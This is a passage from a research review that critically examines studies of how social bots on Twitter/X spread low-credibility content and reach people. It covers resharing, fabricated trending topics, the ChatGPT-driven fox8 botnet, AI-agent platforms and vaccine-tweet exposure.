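Followers also matter less than they did during these experiments, because X now recommends many posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Counting a bot's followers would miss people who see its posts through recommendations or its replies in other people's conversations. Counting the replies it receives could also mislead, because the accounts replying may be using language models too.

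## Whether people pass on what bots post

A bot's posts reach only its followers unless somebody reshares them. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case that people often reshare bots' posts. The researchers collected every public tweet from mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017 that linked to an article from any of 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. These 13.6 million tweets linked to 389,569 articles. For comparison, the researchers also collected 1.1 million tweets linking to articles by fact-checking organisations.

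"Low-credibility" describes the website, so an individual article could be accurate. However, the researchers could verify fewer than 15% of the articles in a random sample. The list also included satire sites such as The Onion, but leaving The Onion out did not affect the results for the most shared articles.

Shao and colleagues ran Botometer on a random sample of the accounts that had shared these articles. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labelled 6% of them as bots, and these had posted 31% of the tweets. The sample appears to be the 915 accounts whose scores the paper plots. If so, the 31% comes from only about 55 bots, and a few extremely active ones could have changed it a lot. Botometer labelled 33% of the 961 accounts that shared the most as bots, and the rest as human.

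These figures measure what bots posted. Shao and colleagues also claim that bots got people to share the articles, based on four other findings about timing, mentions, retweets and the relation between bot and human activity.

### Bots in the first seconds

Shao and colleagues aligned the 1,000 most shared articles by when each first appeared on Twitter. Among the 60,000 accounts they examined, likely bots were more common in the first few seconds after an article appeared than later in the first hour. They conjecture that this early activity exposes many users to an article, making it more likely to go viral.

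Some of the early bots may have been the websites' own feeds. An account that automatically tweets a site's every new headline will be among the first to share each article, including those that later become popular. Such a feed publishes articles rather than amplifying them, and it isn't a social bot if it carries the site's name. Shao and colleagues note that mainstream media run feeds like this, but they report no test that excludes the feeds of the low-credibility sites.

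The analysis also covers only successful articles. Most articles in the data went unnoticed, and bots may have tweeted those just as quickly. Software finds new links faster than people do, so bots would be overrepresented in the first seconds even if everyone ignored them. Comparing early bot activity between articles that spread and articles that didn't would be a much better test, although bot owners might be good at picking articles that were going to spread anyway.

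### Mentions of popular users

Compared with other accounts, those with the highest bot scores tended to mention or reply to users with more followers. One account mentioned @realDonaldTrump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. Shao and colleagues suggest that bots' operators hope these popular users will reshare the linked articles.

This is decent evidence of a tactic. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, also found that bots used mentions more than twice as often as the people who spread the most conspiracy posts. But neither result shows that the tactic works. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the popular users reshared the articles, and someone with millions of followers probably sees only a small fraction of the tweets that mention them.

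### People's retweets of bots

The third and most direct finding is that people retweeted articles posted by likely bots almost as much as articles posted by other people. People also made most of the retweets. The result held with cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for deciding who was human. The researchers concluded that people collectively don't distinguish between low-credibility articles posted by bots and those posted by humans.

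Equal retweet counts don't show that people are as willing to retweet bots as humans. If bots' posts appeared in people's feeds twice as often as human posts but received the same number of retweets, people would be half as likely to retweet a bot's post when they saw one. To know whether people discriminate, a researcher would need to know how often they saw each kind of post, and Twitter didn't release that. Many of the retweets that bots seem to receive could also belong to a few popular human accounts that the classifier mistook for bots.

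Results from other conversations vary widely. Bessi and Ferrara found that bots in the 2016 election conversation were as good as humans at attracting retweets from people. In the Catalan conversation, people rarely interacted with bots. In Li and colleagues' climate protest data, the result depended on the cut-off. People who share articles from unreliable sites may be especially willing to retweet bots.

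### Whether bot tweets bring human tweets

Shao and colleagues also compared how many tweets each article received from likely bots and from likely humans. The human tweets rose "super-linearly", meaning faster than in proportion to the bot tweets. This kind of relation has the form

human tweets = c × (bot tweets)ᵏ, with k greater than 1

If the exponent k were 1.2, for example, an article with ten times as many bot tweets would have about 16 times as many human tweets. Shao and colleagues interpret this as amplification, meaning that bot activity triggers a disproportionate amount of human activity.

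The same pattern can appear if bots have no influence at all. Suppose there are only 500 bots, all programmed to tweet whatever is popular. An obscure article gets 10 tweets from bots and 10 from people. A sensational one gets 500 from bots, one from each, and 5,000 from people. It has 500 times as many human tweets but only 50 times as many bot tweets, even if nobody saw a bot's tweet. Shao and colleagues found no super-linear relation for fact-checking articles, which is some evidence against this simple explanation. But fact-checks differ from other articles and have a different audience, and bots may seldom have tweeted them.

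González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, found that popular news outlets attracted both more bots and more people during political protests. They compared each outlet's prominence on Twitter with its prominence on the web. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, which could suggest that bots had raised their ranking. But the relation disappeared when the researchers divided the number of bots by the number of all accounts retweeting each outlet.

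For fake news, the people who share it may even lead the prominent accounts. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, analysed 30 million tweets with links to news outlets from the five months before the election. For traditional centrist and left-leaning news, the top spreaders largely influenced the activity of Clinton supporters. For fake news, the activity of Trump supporters influenced that of the top spreaders. The top spreaders in the study were not necessarily bots, so this doesn't refute Shao's interpretation, but it makes popularity a serious alternative explanation.

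### Removing accounts from the network

Another way to estimate bots' importance is to delete them from the data and see what is left. Shao and colleagues built a network of 227,363 accounts from retweets of low-credibility articles before the election. They then removed accounts one at a time, together with every retweet each account had made or received, and counted the remaining retweets and distinct articles. They repeated this in different orders, starting with the accounts that had the highest bot scores, those that retweeted most, or the most influential, meaning those that others had retweeted most often.

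Removing the most influential accounts did the most damage to the network, and these accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of distinct articles. It also worked well for reducing the number of retweets once about 10% of the accounts had been removed.

Shao and colleagues conclude that disconnecting a small percentage of accounts, those most likely to be bots, would virtually eliminate the spread of these articles. But 10% of the network is about 22,700 accounts. If 6% of accounts were bots, as in the random sample, only about 13,600 of the 22,700 would have scored above 0.5, and the researchers would have classified the other 9,000 or so as human. Counting distinct articles also gives an article with one retweet as much weight as one with 30,000. Removing accounts that share many obscure links can therefore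 reduce this count a lot without much changing what most people see.

The test deletes every retweet of a removed account's post, as if none of the people who retweeted it would have found the article elsewhere. This exaggerates the account's importance. But the test also misses any influence that bots have by passing on what people write. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author, so removing a bot that retweeted a person's post deletes only the bot's own retweet, not the retweets by people who saw the post in the bot's feed.

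### True and false news

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examines whether bots were the reason false claims spread farther and faster than true ones on Twitter. The study used Twitter's full archive and covered about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of a tweet and all its retweets. The tweets made claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated.

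"The Spread of True and False News Online" (2018) compared how news spread on Twitter with and without bots. The researchers scored accounts with an early version of Botometer and removed the 13.2% that scored 0.5 or higher. Bots made up 14.0% of accounts in false cascades and 10.0% in true ones. True and false cascades were both larger with bots included, but false news still spread more than true news without them. The researchers concluded that bots sped up the spread of both equally, and that false news spreads more because people are more likely to spread it.

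The evidence for "the same rate" is weaker than it looks, because the published sizes are averages of logarithms. When the researchers removed bots, these averages fell by 26% for false cascades and 24% for true ones, but similar percentage falls in a logarithm can mean different percentage falls in size. The table converts the averages back into the number of accounts in a typical cascade (the geometric mean), assuming base-10 logarithms, which fit the study's other figures.

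| What the researchers removed | Share of accounts removed as bots | Typical false cascade | Typical true cascade | False divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more | 13% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| The same accounts, and all retweets of their posts | 13% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.23 |
| Accounts scoring 0.4 or more | 27% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| Accounts scoring 0.3 or more | 54% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
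| Accounts flagged by a second detector | 11% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.38 |

Removing bots at the usual cut-off shrank the typical false cascade by 22% and the typical true one by 13%. False cascades were 49% larger than true ones with bots and 34% larger without them, so bots may explain part of the difference. This is weak evidence, because the standard errors for true stories are about as large as the change. Some cascades also dropped out when the bots were removed, so the averages with and without bots don't cover the same cascades.

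At the two lowest cut-offs, the difference between typical false and true cascades almost disappears. Bots can't explain this, because a cut-off that removes 27% or 54% of all accounts must remove many people. The researchers' main conclusion still holds for the cascades that spread the most. Even with more than half of the accounts removed, the largest false cascade had 35,139 accounts and the largest true one had 1,053.

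Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether bots explain why false news spreads more than true news. Other accounts of their study state its finding too broadly. MIT News' *Study*, the university's announcement, presents humans as "primarily responsible" for the spread of misleading information, and *A new sociology of humans and machines* calls them "ultimately responsible". But if bots had doubled the spread of both true and false news, they would explain none of the difference and still be responsible for half of the spread of false news.

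Deb Roy, one of the study's three authors, was "somewhat surprised" that bots did not play a leading role, according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018). The article also quotes Filippo Menczer, a co-author of Shao's study, warning against underestimating bots.

Shao and colleagues raised two objections in their own article. The first is that Vosoughi's team covered only the small subset of stories that fact-checkers had examined. This is true of the main data, but the team also had students investigate 169 rumours that none of the six fact-checking organisations had examined, and the false ones again spread more than the true ones. This second sample answers the objection for the comparison between true and false stories, but the team doesn't report a separate bot test for it.

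The other objection, that the analysis ignored bots that reshare people's posts, is partly right. Vosoughi and colleagues removed the bots' own retweets and, in a stricter test, also people's retweets of posts written by bots. But they kept retweets by people who had seen a human's post in a bot's feed. They could have estimated the number of these retweets, at least roughly, because they had used Twitter's follower lists to infer who had retweeted from whom. Shao's removal test has the same gap, so neither study measured this route, which Shao and colleagues consider important.

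### Bots compared with verified accounts

González-Bailón and De Domenico compared how central bots and other accounts were in tweets about the Yellow Vests protests in France in late 2018 (about 880,000 accounts) and the 2017 Catalan referendum (about 630,000). They divided the accounts into three groups. Accounts that the classifier labelled as bot-like were called "media" if they had Twitter's blue verification badge and "bots" if they didn't. All the rest were "human". Many of the "media" accounts belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures.

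Media accounts made up less than 1% of accounts but received by far the most retweets per account. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels among the accounts and compared the results with the real network. After they also adjusted for the number of followers, accounts followed and retweets made, media accounts were still much more central than the others, and bots were only slightly more central than humans. Bots retweeted more than chance would predict, but this didn't make them correspondingly central.

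The comparison between bots and humans is hard to trust because González-Bailón and De Domenico classified about 4 in 10 accounts as bots. That is an even higher share than De Domenico, Stella and Ferrara found in their earlier study of the Catalan conversation. If many of these "bots" were people, the two groups would look alike no matter how real bots behaved. González-Bailón and De Domenico also warn that their classifier may perform worse on new data.

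The result for verified accounts is more solid but less surprising. Twitter gave the badge to accounts it considered authentic and of public interest, so in effect it had already selected accounts that people were likely to reshare. The result is also an average per account. In total, media accounts received only a small fraction of all retweets, and bots posted more and interacted with more people because there were so many of them.

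*Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of misinformation about Russia's war in Ukraine, found that 39.4% of the accounts posting it were verified. Among the 378 accounts still available to check, only 12 looked like possible bots, and none of those were verified. The 50 missing accounts may have included more. Accounts created after the invasion received 66.7% fewer retweets on average than older ones, which would be a disadvantage for new bots set up to post about the war.

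Both studies used data from before Twitter began selling verification. A badge no longer means that the company has judged an account to be authentic and notable, and a bot's owner can try to buy one. The finding that verified accounts are far more central than bots therefore can't be assumed to hold on X today.

### Influence during a presidential debate

The widely cited paper *#DEBATENIGHT* (Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. It used 6.5 million tweets from 1.45 million accounts, posted within two hours around the first US presidential debate of 2016.

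The researchers had to estimate who had actually passed a tweet to whom. Like DeVerna's team, they assumed that people prefer recent tweets from accounts with many followers:

probability that a retweet came from account A = (A's followers × e^(−r × time since A's tweet)) / (the same quantity added up over all earlier accounts in the cascade)

The constant r sets how quickly a tweet loses its ability to attract retweets. Suppose Ana, who has 1,000 followers, posts a tweet, and a bot with 9,000 followers retweets it almost at once. If Chloe then retweets it, the formula gives a 90% probability that she got it from the bot. Squaring this probability gives the bot 0.81 units of influence over her. An account's overall influence is its average influence per tweet, calculated over every possible path through each cascade.

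An account with many followers can therefore get a high score just by retweeting, even if no one noticed its retweets. In a simulated network where the true paths were known, the estimated ranking of accounts was similar to the true one, with a correlation of 0.88. There is no such check for the real debate, where the ranking depends on the assumed paths.

Bots also varied widely around the average. They had about ten times as many followers as humans on average, but the median bot had only 190, fewer than the median human's 253. Rizoiu and colleagues write that some bots have very large followings, "but most are simply ignored". They also accept that accounts run by organisations often score as bots. The 2.5 could therefore come largely from a few news outlets and other organisations that nobody would call social bots.

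The researchers counted accounts as bots if their bot score was at least 0.6 and as humans if it was 0.2 or less. This gave 17,561 bots and about 500,000 humans, and left out roughly 60% of all accounts, most of them with scores in between. Separating the groups this way reduces misclassification, but it means bots were compared with the least bot-like third of users rather than with ordinary users in general.

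An account also needed few retweets to rank high for influence. One account with two followers reached the top 1% with a single tweet that received 18 retweets. Nearly three quarters of the users who posted an original tweet received no retweets.

### People who share as much as bots

Many accounts that share hundreds of dubious links belong to people, even though they look automated. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) tracked 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. These supersharers were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women.

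Using Botometer and manual checks, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of the supersharers were bots, with a confidence interval from 2.0% to 12.2%. The supersharers' posting times and sessions were no different from other users', and they were no more likely to use apps that support automation. But they retweeted more: retweets made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's tweets, compared with 32.7% for the panel as a whole. The researchers think most supersharers were pressing the retweet button over and over, though they can't rule out more sophisticated automation.

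This is good evidence that people can produce the kind of volume that Shao and colleagues attributed to bots. It doesn't show how much bots contributed, because the panel excluded most of them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to voter records by full name and location, and kept only people whose names were unique in their city or state. A social bot with an invented name would rarely match a real voter. So the 7.1% can't be compared with the 33% that Shao and colleagues found among their most active accounts, which could be any accounts on Twitter.

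*Unmasking Superspreaders* had no such filter. With a low cut-off of 0.4, it classified 918 of 7,043 accounts (13%) as bots, and they posted 35,109 tweets about conspiracy theories. The paper's statistical tests appear to cover about 805,000 tweets, which would put the bots' share at roughly 4%. In Shao's data, bots were a smaller share of the accounts but posted 31% of the tweets. The topics, years and selection of accounts all differ, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for dubious content in general.

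### What the two sides disagree about

Shao's and Vosoughi's teams agree that bots add to the spread of false or unreliable stories and that people do most of the retweeting. Even in Shao's removal test, most accounts at the centre of the network were human. The teams disagree about how many human retweets would have happened without bots.

The recorded retweets of a false story can be the same whether or not bots influenced people. A story might get 200 retweets from bots and 800 from people. Without the bots, it would still have got all 800 human retweets if the bots had influenced nobody, but only 400 if half of those people saw it only because bots had spread it. Shao and colleagues infer a large effect from timing and correlations, which a story's popularity could also produce. Vosoughi and colleagues remove the bots from the data afterwards, which leaves most of the human retweets in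 place even if bots prompted them.

The studies also differ on whether bots favour falsehood. Shao and colleagues found signs that bots amplified low-credibility articles but no such signs for fact-checks, while Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots accelerated true and false claims about equally. These results are compatible because a fact-check is not the same as a true news story, and an article from an unreliable site is not necessarily false.

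The disagreement matters most for what platforms should do. Shao and colleagues suggest curbing bots, perhaps by making accounts prove they are human before they post links. Vosoughi and colleagues want more emphasis on people's behaviour, for example through labels on false stories. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest limits on retweeting, which would restrain both bots and very active people without platforms having to tell them apart.

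## Whether bots that interact with each other reach anyone else

When one bot reshares another bot's post, the reshare reaches people only if they follow the resharing bot or if the activity changes what the platform shows. People who follow only the author could have seen the post anyway. Suppose 1,000 bots have only each other as followers, and each reshares one post by every other bot. No person would see any of the resulting 999,000 reshares unless the platform's ranking responded to the reshare counts.

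### How often bots reshare bots

In the 2019 conversation about the Spanish election, at most 2% of interactions involving a bot were between two bots. Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, found much more interaction between bots in US politics, where about half of bots' retweets were of other bots.

Luceri and colleagues studied tweets about the 2018 midterm elections, posted between December 2017 and December 2018. They started from a published collection of 171 million tweets, of which 74% could still be downloaded, and kept the 98 million tweets from 943,126 accounts they had already classified with Botometer. They had labelled 20% of these accounts as bots, and those bots posted 43% of the tweets. The 31,772 bots that averaged more than one tweet a day posted 88% of the bots' tweets.

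Humans' posts received 59% of all retweets and bots' posts received 41%. In the paper's data, bots made 32.7 million retweets and humans made 39.4 million, so the bots' even split can be converted into shares of all retweets. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Of a human's post | Of a bot's post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets by humans | 36% | 18% | 55% |
| Retweets by bots | 23% | 23% | 45% |
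| Total | 59% | 41% | 100% |

On these figures, people retweeted bots about 13 million times. This is a third of all retweets by people, the same share that Luceri and colleagues report. If the labels are right, these bots reached people as well as each other. The 16 million or so retweets between bots don't measure how many people they reached. Luceri and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people retweeted bots because they are bad at recognising inaccurate sources. People may simply have agreed with the posts.

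The Spanish figure of 2% is a share of all interactions with a bot at either end, while the American figure of one half is a share of the retweets that bots made. This difference explains little of the gap, because the Spanish figure would still be at most 3% as a share of the interactions that bots initiated.

A better explanation is that accounts labelled as bots wrote far more of what everybody reshared in the American data. There, 34% of people's retweets were of bots, while in the Spanish data only about 1.5% of people's interactions were with bots. Bots retweeted other bots about one and a half times as often as people retweeted bots in the American data, and interacted with them at most twice as often as people did in the Spanish data. Most of the gap between the two datasets therefore has little to do with bots favouring each other.

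How each study labelled bots probably matters too. Luceri and colleagues labelled 20% of the accounts as bots, compared with 5% in the Spanish study. A looser definition counts more of the popular human accounts as bots, which adds to the retweets that bots seem to receive from people and from other bots.

Bots seem to have changed whom they replied to between the 2016 and 2018 US elections. In 2016, Bessi and Ferrara found that bots replied mostly to other bots. In the 2018 data, bots replied mostly to people, but only about 12% of people's replies went to bots. Luceri and colleagues suspect that bots had become advanced enough to start conversations with people but not to engage them. It's also possible that more bots were replying to politicians and other popular accounts, which requires no conversational skill. The two studies also selected accounts differently, and replies were only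 5% of what the bots posted in 2018.

Luceri and colleagues also conclude that some bots quickly gained trust and a central position in the network. They used a k-core decomposition, which keeps removing accounts with fewer than k connections until every remaining account has at least k. As k rose, the most active bots made up a growing share of the remaining accounts. But this is weak evidence that people trusted these bots, because the method measures how densely accounts are connected, whether they belong to people or bots. A group of 501 bots that all retweeted each other would remain up to k = 500, the highest value in the study, without a single retweet from a person.

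### Looking established

Bots can follow each other so that their profiles look less suspicious to people. Boshmaf's bots on Facebook and Freitas's on Twitter both started this way. All the bots in each main experiment did it, so the results don't show how much it helped.

Ferrara found mutual following on a much larger scale among accounts that posted spam in Twitter's conversation about tobacco and e-cigarettes. From over 9 million tweets posted between January and September 2015, he separated out 3.06 million that contained at least one of 87 spam keywords, such as "giveaway" and "bluray". About 74,000 accounts had posted more than one of these tweets. For each account, he calculated two ratios:

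connectivity growth = (1 + followers gained per day) / (1 + accounts newly followed per day)

activity rate = (1 + retweets received per day) / (1 + tweets posted per day)

Over 46,000 accounts gained followers faster than they followed others, but received fewer retweets than they posted tweets. Ferrara called these social spam bots. He called about 27,000 others traditional spammers. They gained followers more slowly than they followed others, and also received fewer retweets than they posted tweets. Only 438 accounts both gained followers faster than they followed others and received more retweets than they posted tweets. These included the official accounts of films, television shows and tobacco sellers.

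Many of the social spam bots followed each other, which Ferrara says made them look influential. But mutual following can't explain why their followers grew faster than the number of accounts they followed, because each bot in a pair gains one follower and follows one more account. Some of the group's new followers must have come from outside it. They could have been people, which would be a real audience, or bots from other networks.

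It is also unclear how many of the 46,000 accounts were bots, because Ferrara labelled them by their two ratios rather than by a separate test for automation. A shop whose staff post discount codes all day and slowly gain customers as followers would get the same label.

Ferrara assumed that people paid attention to the spam but didn't measure whether they did. Retweets would have been the clearest sign, but these accounts received few for the amount they posted, and he suspected that spam bots might be retweeting each other. He inferred that the spam was effective because its daily volume roughly doubled during the year, and he reasoned that it would have declined if it cost more than it brought in. This argument is weak because automated posts cost so little that a campaign could grow for months with hardly any customers.

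### Inflated counts

Bots can also follow an account or like its posts just to raise its follower and like counts. If a café buys 10,000 bot followers, its next post goes to 10,000 feeds that nobody reads. The purchase brings in people only if they see the follower count as a sign of popularity, or if the bots' activity leads the platform to show the café's posts more widely.

In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) mention "like farms", which produce fake likes on Facebook to push posts to the top of people's feeds. Their study is about Twitter and doesn't test how well this works.

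Some of what is known about fake engagement on Facebook comes from Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom the company fired in 2020. On her last day, she posted a memo to colleagues with evidence that governments in countries such as Azerbaijan and Honduras were using fake accounts to influence the public, according to the Associated Press report *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021).

Zhang worked mainly on the team that dealt with fake likes, comments, shares and fans. In her essay *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement* (Zhang, 2021), she writes that the accounts producing them were rare in the West but common in the Global South. Many belonged to real people. Millions of users had signed up for "autolikers", programs that promise likes for a user's posts in exchange for access to the account. The programs then use these accounts to like other people's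 posts. In a passage that Willison (2021) quotes, Zhang calls this "possibly the largest single source of existing inauthentic activity on Facebook" during her time there. She adds that Facebook could ban fake accounts but was unwilling to disable real users' accounts.

These accounts belong to real people, like the profiles that some people volunteered for political automation in Britain in 2017. The owners' friends could come across the fake activity, whereas a newly invented profile has no friends to see it.

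Zhang had inside knowledge of the problem, so her account is good evidence that fake engagement was widespread. It doesn't measure how many more people saw or responded to posts because of the fake engagement. The popularity of autolikers shows that users wanted higher counts, but they may have wanted them for status, whether or not strangers paid more attention.

### Fabricated trends

Twitter's list of trending topics gave bots a way to reach people who didn't follow any of them. Elmas and colleagues found that operators in Turkey used large groups of accounts to put chosen phrases on this list. The accounts posted the phrase at roughly the same moment, each adding random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and usually deleted their tweets within ten minutes. Twitter updated the trends every five minutes but didn't check whether the tweets behind them still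 existed. People who clicked on the phrase often found none of the original tweets, so the operator's client could post something and appear first.

The researchers confirmed the method by signing up their own account for a free follower service. The service took over the account and posted 563 tweets from it in six months, deleting each one soon afterwards.

They then searched a 1% sample of all tweets for trends with at least four of these deleted tweets, or about 400 on Twitter as a whole. Between June 2015 and September 2019, they found 19,485 different phrases that operators had pushed this way with 108,682 accounts. In the summer of 2019, such phrases made up an average of 47.5% of Turkey's top five trends each day and 19.7% of the top ten trends worldwide. In 71% of the cases from that summer, the accounts had deleted all their tweets before the phrase reached the trends list.

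Not all of these accounts were bots. In a sample of 1,031 that were still active, 486 had original posts and conversations that looked human. Elmas and colleagues suspect that most of these accounts belonged to real people and that the operators had gained access to them. They interviewed 13 owners, who either didn't know about the problem or didn't think it was serious enough to deal with.

Public interest in the fabricated trends varied widely. Only the operators' accounts tweeted #SamsununAdresiMacellanCafe, an advertisement for a café. About a third of the phrases that trended in 2019 advertised betting sites and other illicit or spam services, and real users rarely tweeted about them. But #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians Get Out") set off a widespread controversy in September 2018. News media discussed it, users of the Turkish discussion site Ekşi Sözlük posted 265 entries about it, and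 several academic papers wrongly attributed the hashtag to the public.

This is much better evidence of human attention than exists for mutual following or purchased counts, but it comes from selected cases. Elmas and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't directly measure how people engaged with the trends. In their 2019 data, about 147,000 accounts posted fabricated phrases without deleting the tweets, and only 817 of them had pushed phrases onto the trends list. Many other accounts therefore used the phrases, but some may have belonged to the clients' own campaigns.

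It is also unclear how much of the discussion would have happened without the trend. The slogan #ÇünküÇaldılar ("Because They Stole"), about alleged vote-stealing in Istanbul's 2019 election, received 352 entries on Ekşi Sözlük. But pro-government groups had openly organised the campaign and one of the candidates had joined it, so people could have heard the slogan elsewhere. Comparing phrases that trended with similar ones that narrowly failed to trend would help to separate the effect of trending from that of other exposure. The researchers found 1,085 hashtags that failed to trend, but some contained phone numbers or swear words, which makes them a poor comparison.

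Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the method in July 2019 and again in June 2020, and the operators were still using it in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same pattern of tweets posted in bulk, usually within a minute, and then deleted. These studies can't show whether the method still works on X.

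### The fox8 network

Bots that use language models can reply to each other with text that looks like a real conversation. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write such replies and much of their other content. Yang and Menczer named the network fox8 after one of the websites it promoted.

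The researchers found the network by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often included when it refused a request. Some bots had posted these refusals by accident. When the researchers checked 100 of the accounts that had used the phrase, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Several of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers used those links to find the rest of the network.

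The fox8 accounts had 74 followers each on average, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts. That leaves about 60 outside followers per account, or nearly 69,000 follows in total. The direct human audience can't have been larger than this and was probably much smaller, since some followers may have been bots and others may have followed several fox8 accounts. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, while the three websites dated only from February 2023. If the operator had bought or taken over old accounts, many of the followers could have come with them.

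Yang and Menczer compared the fox8 network with 7,972 other accounts that had used the same phrase. Replies linked 0.2% of possible pairs of accounts within fox8, compared with 0.016% among the others. Replies and retweets between the two groups were extremely rare. This may mean that outsiders mostly ignored the bots, but the evidence is weak because the comparison accounts had discussed AI while fox8 mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

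Yang and Menczer think the bots interacted to boost their engagement figures. This is plausible, because fox8 accounts also filled the replies, retweets and likes of @GlobalEconNews, the official account of one of the three websites. However, the researchers didn't measure how people responded to the bots or how many visited the sites, so it is again an assumption that the bots got people's attention.

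Following each other also made the bots easier to detect as a group. Follower counts normally vary widely, and many accounts have only a few followers, but most fox8 accounts had a similar number of followers inside the network. Botometer, which scored the accounts one at a time, missed nearly all of them. Because careless posts exposed this network, it may not be typical of others that use language models.

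### Platforms populated by AI agents

Chirper.ai is a platform similar to X on which every account is an AI agent run by a language model. Each agent starts with a short personality description, remembers its past actions, and chooses whether to post, reply, like or follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

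The resulting network resembled human ones in that about 43% of follows were mutual and a few agents had far more followers than the rest. But it also had an unusual cluster of agents with 10 to 25 connections. Agents tended to follow others that posted similar things, and the posts of connected agents became more alike over time. Agents that had posted something toxic received more likes, views and comments on average than those that hadn't.

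Popular accounts and busy discussions can develop without any human participants. Follower counts and replies are therefore poor evidence of a human audience on X or Facebook, unless someone has checked who is behind them.

Hashemi and Macy's study can't show whether people would follow these agents or read their conversations. They note that the agents might behave differently on a platform they shared with people. The agents also differ from social bots on X because everyone knows that all the accounts on Chirper.ai are automated. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) report in *When Nobody Around Is Real* that people can watch the platform but not take part. Hashemi and Macy's data on interactions between agents don't show how many people watch.

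Yu and colleagues studied Social.AI, where bots do have a human audience. Each user posts to a crowd of AI followers that reply automatically. They analysed 883 public comments about the app and asked 20 people to use it for a week and keep a diary. The participants brought social expectations to the AI followers, and some enjoyed the attention at first. Many later felt loss and fatigue because the replies were repetitive, shallow and too flattering. One public commenter, who felt lonely on other platforms because nobody responded, said the bots felt "pretty real".

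This is direct evidence that people can pay attention to a crowd of accounts they know are bots. But the diary participants had agreed to use the app, and its bots were replying to them. People scrolling through X have much less reason to read what bots post to each other.

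## How many people see bot posts, and what changes as a result

Most people who see a post neither like it nor share it, so the number of reshares gives only a vague idea of how many people saw it. Reach also depends on how many followers the resharing accounts have. Reshares by 100 accounts with ten followers each can put a post in at most 1,000 more feeds, while one reshare by an account with a million followers can put it in up to a million.

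Twitter's figures for Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US election suggest that posts can get many views but few reactions. In two and a half months, the company counted 288 million views of the accounts' posts but only 1.4 million likes, retweets, replies and similar reactions, or about one for every 200 views. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, note that Twitter later added accounts to its list of these accounts without updating the view count, so the two figures may not cover the same posts.

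View counts are unreliable too, because bots can inflate them. Russian operators were doing this on X before the 2026 US midterm elections, with fabricated posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

Outside researchers have instead estimated exposure from who follows whom. They take a sample of users, list the accounts each one follows, collect what those accounts posted or retweeted, and count the posts that came from bots. This measures potential exposure, which is usually higher than what people actually saw because nobody reads everything in their feed. It can also be too low, since it leaves out posts that people find through searches, trending topics (including fabricated trends) or recommendations. Leaving those out mattered less in the 2010s than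 it would now that X recommends so many posts.

### Vaccine tweets in American feeds

Dunn and colleagues used this method in 2020 to find out how often bots' tweets about vaccines reached ordinary users. They sampled 53,188 active Twitter users in the United States and analysed 21 million tweets about vaccines from January 2017 to December 2019.

| Potential exposures per user | Median | Middle half of users |
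|---|---|---|
| All tweets about vaccines | 757 | 168 to 4,435 |
| Tweets critical of vaccines | 27 | 6 to 169 |
| Tweets about vaccines from bots | 0 | 0 to 12 |

The median user could have seen about five tweets about vaccines a week. For at least half of the users, none of the vaccine tweets they could have seen in almost three years came from bots. A quarter could have seen 12 or more from bots, an average of at least one every three months.

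Only 2.1% of users, or about 1,100 people, ever retweeted a bot's tweet about vaccines, while 36.7% retweeted any tweet on the subject. Among the 5.8% of users whose vaccine tweets were mostly critical of vaccines, 8.8% retweeted a bot on the subject, so this group made up about a quarter of everyone who did.

Dunn (2020), in *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?*, concluded that bots and anti-vaccine posts are a tiny part of what most Twitter users see, and the figures support this well. Dunn's statement in the University of Sydney (2020) announcement that bots play "little to no role in shaping vaccine discourse" is less well supported. Bots that reach few people directly could still influence a journalist or a popular campaigner, and the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

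Errors in identifying bots probably don't undermine the main result. Gallwitz and Kreil found that nearly all the flagged accounts they checked in these data belonged to people, so real exposure to bots may have been even lower. It would be higher only if the classifier had missed many bots. The figures seem to leave out people's tweets that reached users through a bot's retweet.

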